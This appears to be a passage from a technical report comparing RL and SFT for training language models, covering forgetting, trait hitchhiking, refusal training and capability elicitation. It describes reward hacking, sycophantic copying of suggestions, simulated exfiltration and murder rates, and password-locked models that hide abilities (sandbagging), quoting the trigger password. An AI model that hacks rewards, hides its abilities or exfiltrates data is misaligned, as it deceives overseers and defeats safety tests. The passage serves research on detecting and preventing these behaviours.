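RL made Qwen worse on 6 of the 14 tasks and Gemma worse on 10. On 8 of the 14, the same RL data improved one model and made the other worse, although some of these changes are smaller than one point. A developer therefore cannot assume a recipe that transferred well on one model will do so on another.

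A lower score does not always mean the model has lost knowledge. Given a tool-use prompt about axolotls, the base model made a single correct tool call. After RL, Qwen made the same call, but then imitated the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, so the grader marked the response wrong.

The strategy model that Cheng and colleagues used to explain changes in coverage also applies to forgetting. In this model, RL favours every strategy that solves the training problems, while SFT favours only those in the demonstrations, so SFT suppresses more of the strategies that other tasks need. The demonstrations were written by a Qwen model and are probably closer to the solutions Qwen already produces, which could explain why SFT lowered Qwen's score on only 10 of the 14 tasks but Gemma's on all 14. But Gemma, unlike Qwen, had already been instruction-tuned, so it also had more learned abilities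 to lose.

The SFT columns probably exaggerate the lasting damage. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and a score of zero suggests that the models gave no readable answer. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on solutions by the same teacher, its HaluEval score rose from 54.7% to 72.8%. They made eight passes over their data, while Cheng and colleagues stopped after one and a half, when the model may still have been in the dip. The two teams' test settings also differ, since the base model scored 54.7% in Ren and colleagues' tests and 35.8% in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

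### The trade-off for weak models

RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but that is of little use to a model that cannot learn by RL. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT on the card game, every RL run failed, because the base model wrote long, rambling answers from which the verifier could not extract a solution. SFT may be the only one of the two methods that teaches such a model anything, though it may also cause some forgetting.

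The KL account suggests that forgetting is partly unavoidable, because learning a task requires a minimum shift from the base model, and weaker models need a larger one. Making a model with success rate $p$ always correct requires a KL(trained‖base) of at least $\log(1/p)$, whatever the method. This minimum is 0.69 for a model that succeeds half the time and 6.9 for one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. KL(base‖trained), which predicts forgetting better, also has a higher minimum for the weaker model. Reaching 98% accuracy requires at least 1.27 for the first model and 3.90 for the second.

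Developers can still avoid adding to that distance by choosing targets carefully. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, the best targets came from an RL-trained copy of the same model, but no such copy is available when RL fails on that model. Shorter solutions are one alternative. Ren and colleagues found that training Qwen3-8B on only the final write-ups raised its instruction-following score from 54.8% to 63.7%, while training on the full long solutions raised it to 56.6%. But the write-ups added less than one point on MATH500, where the long solutions added 13. On-policy distillation is another option, because the student writes the answers itself.

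Switching from SFT to RL once the model sometimes succeeds should limit further forgetting, but it may not reverse the forgetting that has already occurred. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to a model that had received too much SFT, the model kept applying the training rule even when the rule had changed.

How much these effects matter depends on what the model is for. Getting worse at science questions is acceptable for a small model that only repairs PowerShell scripts, but not for a general assistant. Either way, the developer needs to test the abilities the product depends on, both before and after training, in the format the product will use.

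## Safety training and tests for hidden abilities

RL reinforces whatever earns the reward, so it can make bad behaviour more common as well as good. For example, a programming model might learn to pass the unit tests by a trick instead of solving the problem, which is a form of reward hacking. The model has to produce the trick at least occasionally before RL can reinforce it, just as it does with a rare correct answer. This requirement also affects safety training and limits what testers can learn about a model by training it.

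### How a fault spreads

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for how any trait of a model's answers changes in one update. Let $s$ be 1 for an answer that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and let $T$ be the share of answers that show it. Let $\omega$ be an answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Then

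$$\Delta T=\text{Cov}(\omega,s)=T(1-T)\,(\bar\omega_1-\bar\omega_0)$$

Here $\bar\omega_1$ is the average of $\omega$ over answers with the trait, and $\bar\omega_0$ is the average over answers without it. The covariance is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. For any yes-or-no trait, the expression on the right follows from the covariance.

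Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common without rewarding it directly, if the trait tends to occur in rewarded answers. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". Suppose a model is rewarded only for correctness and copies the user's suggested answer 20% of the time. Its copied answers are right 75% of the time, and its other answers 40% of the time. If an update makes every correct answer 10% more likely, the share of copied answers rises from 20% to about 21.1%.

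Because of the factor $T(1-T)$, the gradient argument for rare answers also applies to safety training. For the same difference in $\omega$, a trait found in 0.1% of answers grows about 160 times more slowly than one found in 20%, and a trait found in none does not grow at all.

Soubki and colleagues tested the formula by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and they varied how often it was right, from 10% to 90%. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The formula's estimates closely tracked the change. Copying probably earned more reward because a suggestion that is right half the time is more accurate than a guess among four options, and may well be more accurate than such a small model's own arithmetic.

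This is good evidence about traits that are common from the start, since even random guesses match the suggestion a quarter of the time. The evidence about absent traits comes from a simulation with 16 possible answers per prompt, in which a trait could not increase or decrease if none of the answers showed it.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Earlier debate relied mostly on qualitative arguments. Tests across several RL pipelines supported the framework, and the hope is that developers can use such measurements to remove the cause of a misaligned trait.

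### Rare faults in long training runs

A fault too rare to show up in testing can still be common enough for RL to find. If a model hacks its reward once in 100,000 answers, a test of 10,000 answers has a 90% chance of missing it. DeepSeek's RL run on Qwen2.5-32B generated over five million answers, and a run of that size would sample the hack about 50 times even if its rate never rose.

The effect of those 50 samples depends on the other answers in their groups. GRPO strongly reinforces a hack that is the only success in its group, but does not reinforce it if all the other attempts solve the problem honestly. Hacks should therefore spread fastest on problems the model cannot yet solve, which developers might also choose for training in order to extend its abilities. This is an inference from the GRPO formula and needs a direct test.

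In a November 2025 study of reward hacking, researchers at Anthropic gave models knowledge of the hacks before RL. This makes early hacks more likely, so it is a sensible way to study what happens once a model starts hacking, but it provides much less evidence about how often a model would discover the hacks unaided.

Developers might be able to prevent a fault by making it very rare before RL begins. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that developers should influence what a model tries, because the reward only evaluates behaviour that the model samples. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also supports intervening early, because whatever is already common before RL tends to become even more common relative to the alternatives during training.

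But a low starting rate may not be enough. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reasoning about how to get reward can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the RL tasks are varied enough. This is plausibly because thinking about what the grader rewards can help on every task, while a trick for one programming task helps only on that task. These arguments about motivation rest mainly on theory and toy models, so they are much less certain than the results on copied suggestions.

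### Teaching reasoning models to refuse

Refusing a harmful request is usually a better target for RL than solving a very hard problem, because most models already refuse some of the time. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, compared RL with SFT for this purpose. For SFT they used STAR-1, R2D-R1 and SafeChain, three existing sets of safety examples with long reasoning. For RL they used the STAR-1 prompts, and a separate reward model scored the answers.

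The table gives two safety scores and two reasoning scores. In AttaQ, a reward model gives each answer to an adversarial question a score from 0 to 1. AIR-Bench measures the share of risky requests that the tested model refuses.

| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 26% | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 25% | 48.5% | 42.6% |
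| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 41% | 46.5% | 39.6% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 59% | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 66% | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 40% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 29% | 57.0% | 67.6% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 43% | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 51% | 59.8% | 74.7% |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.81 | 58% | 58.3% | 75.2% |

RL gave the best safety scores on both models, but its lead over SFT on the STAR-1 dataset was much smaller than the differences between the SFT datasets. SFT on SafeChain made Qwen3-8B less safe than it was before training. After RL, Qwen3-8B's score on the reasoning benchmark GPQA-Diamond fell by about a point.

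The starting rates help explain why RL worked. If the distilled model had a 26% chance of refusing each training prompt, 91% of groups of eight answers would have contained both refusals and harmful answers. Actual refusal rates vary between prompts, but the reward model's graded scores also let RL learn from differences between two harmful answers.

SFT depended more than RL on how well the data matched the model. On AttaQ, SFT with STAR-1 raised the distilled model's score by 0.39, but it raised the score of Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model with a different architecture, by only 0.02. Jia and colleagues think this is because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the STAR-1 solutions, so they resemble what a model distilled from R1 would write. Granite also started with a higher safety score and had less room to improve. RL did better than SFT on Granite too.

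Jia and colleagues also suggest that SFT damages reasoning by making the model too certain. They measured entropy at words such as "wait" and "but", where a model may change its approach. On AIME 2024, this entropy fell from 3.12 bits to 2.73 after SFT on STAR-1, and only to 3.00 after RL. But the SFT model's accuracy on that test didn't fall.

The comparison covers models of up to 8 billion parameters and doesn't test targeted attempts to bypass their refusals. None of the benchmarks counts refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100% on AIR-Bench. The results show that RL can effectively teach a model to refuse, but not that the model reliably distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

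### Alignment training on another model's reasoning

When a developer wants a model to adopt a new principle, the model may produce few good answers for RL to reinforce, so SFT on a stronger model's answers is the obvious choice. Including the reasons for a behaviour in the training answers can help the model apply it to other kinds of question. In an experiment from *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026), Qwen3-4B was trained to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box. It then boxed about 10% of its answers to other questions. When every training answer began with a sentence stating the rule, that figure rose to 94.5%. A neutral sentence that did not mention boxes also raised it, to 62.5%, so the content of the sentence explains only part of the effect.

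Their larger experiment shows that training on another model's reasoning can have drawbacks. They trained Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 answers in which Claude Opus reasoned from a philosophy of impermanence. They wanted to reduce self-interested misbehaviour, which they measured as the average rate of murder and exfiltration (smuggling data out) in simulated scenarios.

| Training | GPQA-Diamond | Misbehaviour |
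|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Opus's answers | 48% | about 2% |
| Qwen's own answers based on the philosophy | 61% | 12% |
| Opus's answers mixed with Qwen's answers to ordinary prompts | 69% | 4% |
| Opus's answers, then Qwen's answers to ordinary prompts | 71% | 41% |

Some of these figures come from separate test sessions, so small differences mean little, but the 22-point drop on GPQA-Diamond is large. In a related run that updated all the parameters, the model gave no readable final answer to about 29% of the questions, versus 2% for the base model. It also did worse on the questions it finished.

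Mixing in about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers to ordinary prompts prevented most of the damage, even though those answers had nothing to do with the philosophy. The same prompts didn't help when Claude Sonnet wrote the answers, and GPQA-Diamond accuracy was only 39%.

The likely cause is that SFT gives heavy weight to improbable tokens. De la Fuente and Conmy tested a version of the Opus training that ignored the 5% of tokens to which Qwen assigned the lowest probability. GPQA-Diamond accuracy was 63% instead of 48%, and misbehaviour stayed low at about 4%. The benefit was smaller when training updated all the parameters, so those tokens are probably not the whole explanation.

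The order of training also mattered. When Qwen trained on its own ordinary answers after the Opus training, it regained its reasoning ability but returned to its old rate of misbehaviour. A released model that had learned the philosophy through SFT alone showed the same kind of loss in a separate test. At the worst point, further training on harmless data had undone 88% of the reduction in misbehaviour, compared with 39% for a version that had first trained on synthetic documents. Each figure comes from a single run.

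This is a problem for the usual order of SFT followed by RL, because a safety behaviour that SFT installs may not last through RL. De la Fuente and Conmy used only SFT, so it is still unknown whether RL on mathematics or code would also erase the behaviour. RL affects other tasks less than SFT does, which is a reason to expect less damage, but this is an extrapolation.

### Fine-tuning as a test of ability

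Testers can't rely on prompts alone to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, because the model may be able to do more than its responses show. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes discovered a model's abilities long after its release. Testers can also fine-tune the model on the task and then measure how well it performs.

To find out whether the remedy works, researchers need a model with a hidden ability that they already know about. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They used SFT on two kinds of examples:

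- If the prompt contained the password, the target was a strong model's answer.
- If the prompt contained no password or a wrong one, the target was a weak model's answer.

The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. The model looks weak to a tester who doesn't know the password, but it still has the strong model's ability.

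Krasheninnikov (2024) reported that SFT on a few demonstrations was enough to unlock the models' hidden abilities. This is consistent with SFT giving extra weight to rare answers. Testers who can score answers but have no demonstrations can use RL instead, but RL has little to reinforce if the model withholds its successful answers.

How easily an ability can be recovered may depend as much on how it was hidden as on the ability itself. SFT had produced the weak behaviour, and de la Fuente and Conmy's results show that a little further SFT can remove behaviour that earlier SFT produced. Weak behaviour with another cause could be harder to undo. *The Elicitation Game* therefore also tests elicitation methods on models whose abilities were hidden by a new training procedure.

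A successful fine-tuning test can wrongly suggest that a model had a hidden ability, because the demonstrations may have taught the ability instead of revealing it. Testers can check by fine-tuning a model known to lack the ability on the same demonstrations. If that model improves just as much, the test has measured how quickly the task can be learned.

A failed test is harder to interpret. If SFT on good demonstrations doesn't improve performance, that is some evidence that the model lacks the ability. If RL doesn't improve performance, successes may have been too rare for the number of attempts. Experiments on mathematics and code support this explanation for RL's failure in models that rarely find the right answer, but applying it to a model that hides its abilities is an extrapolation.
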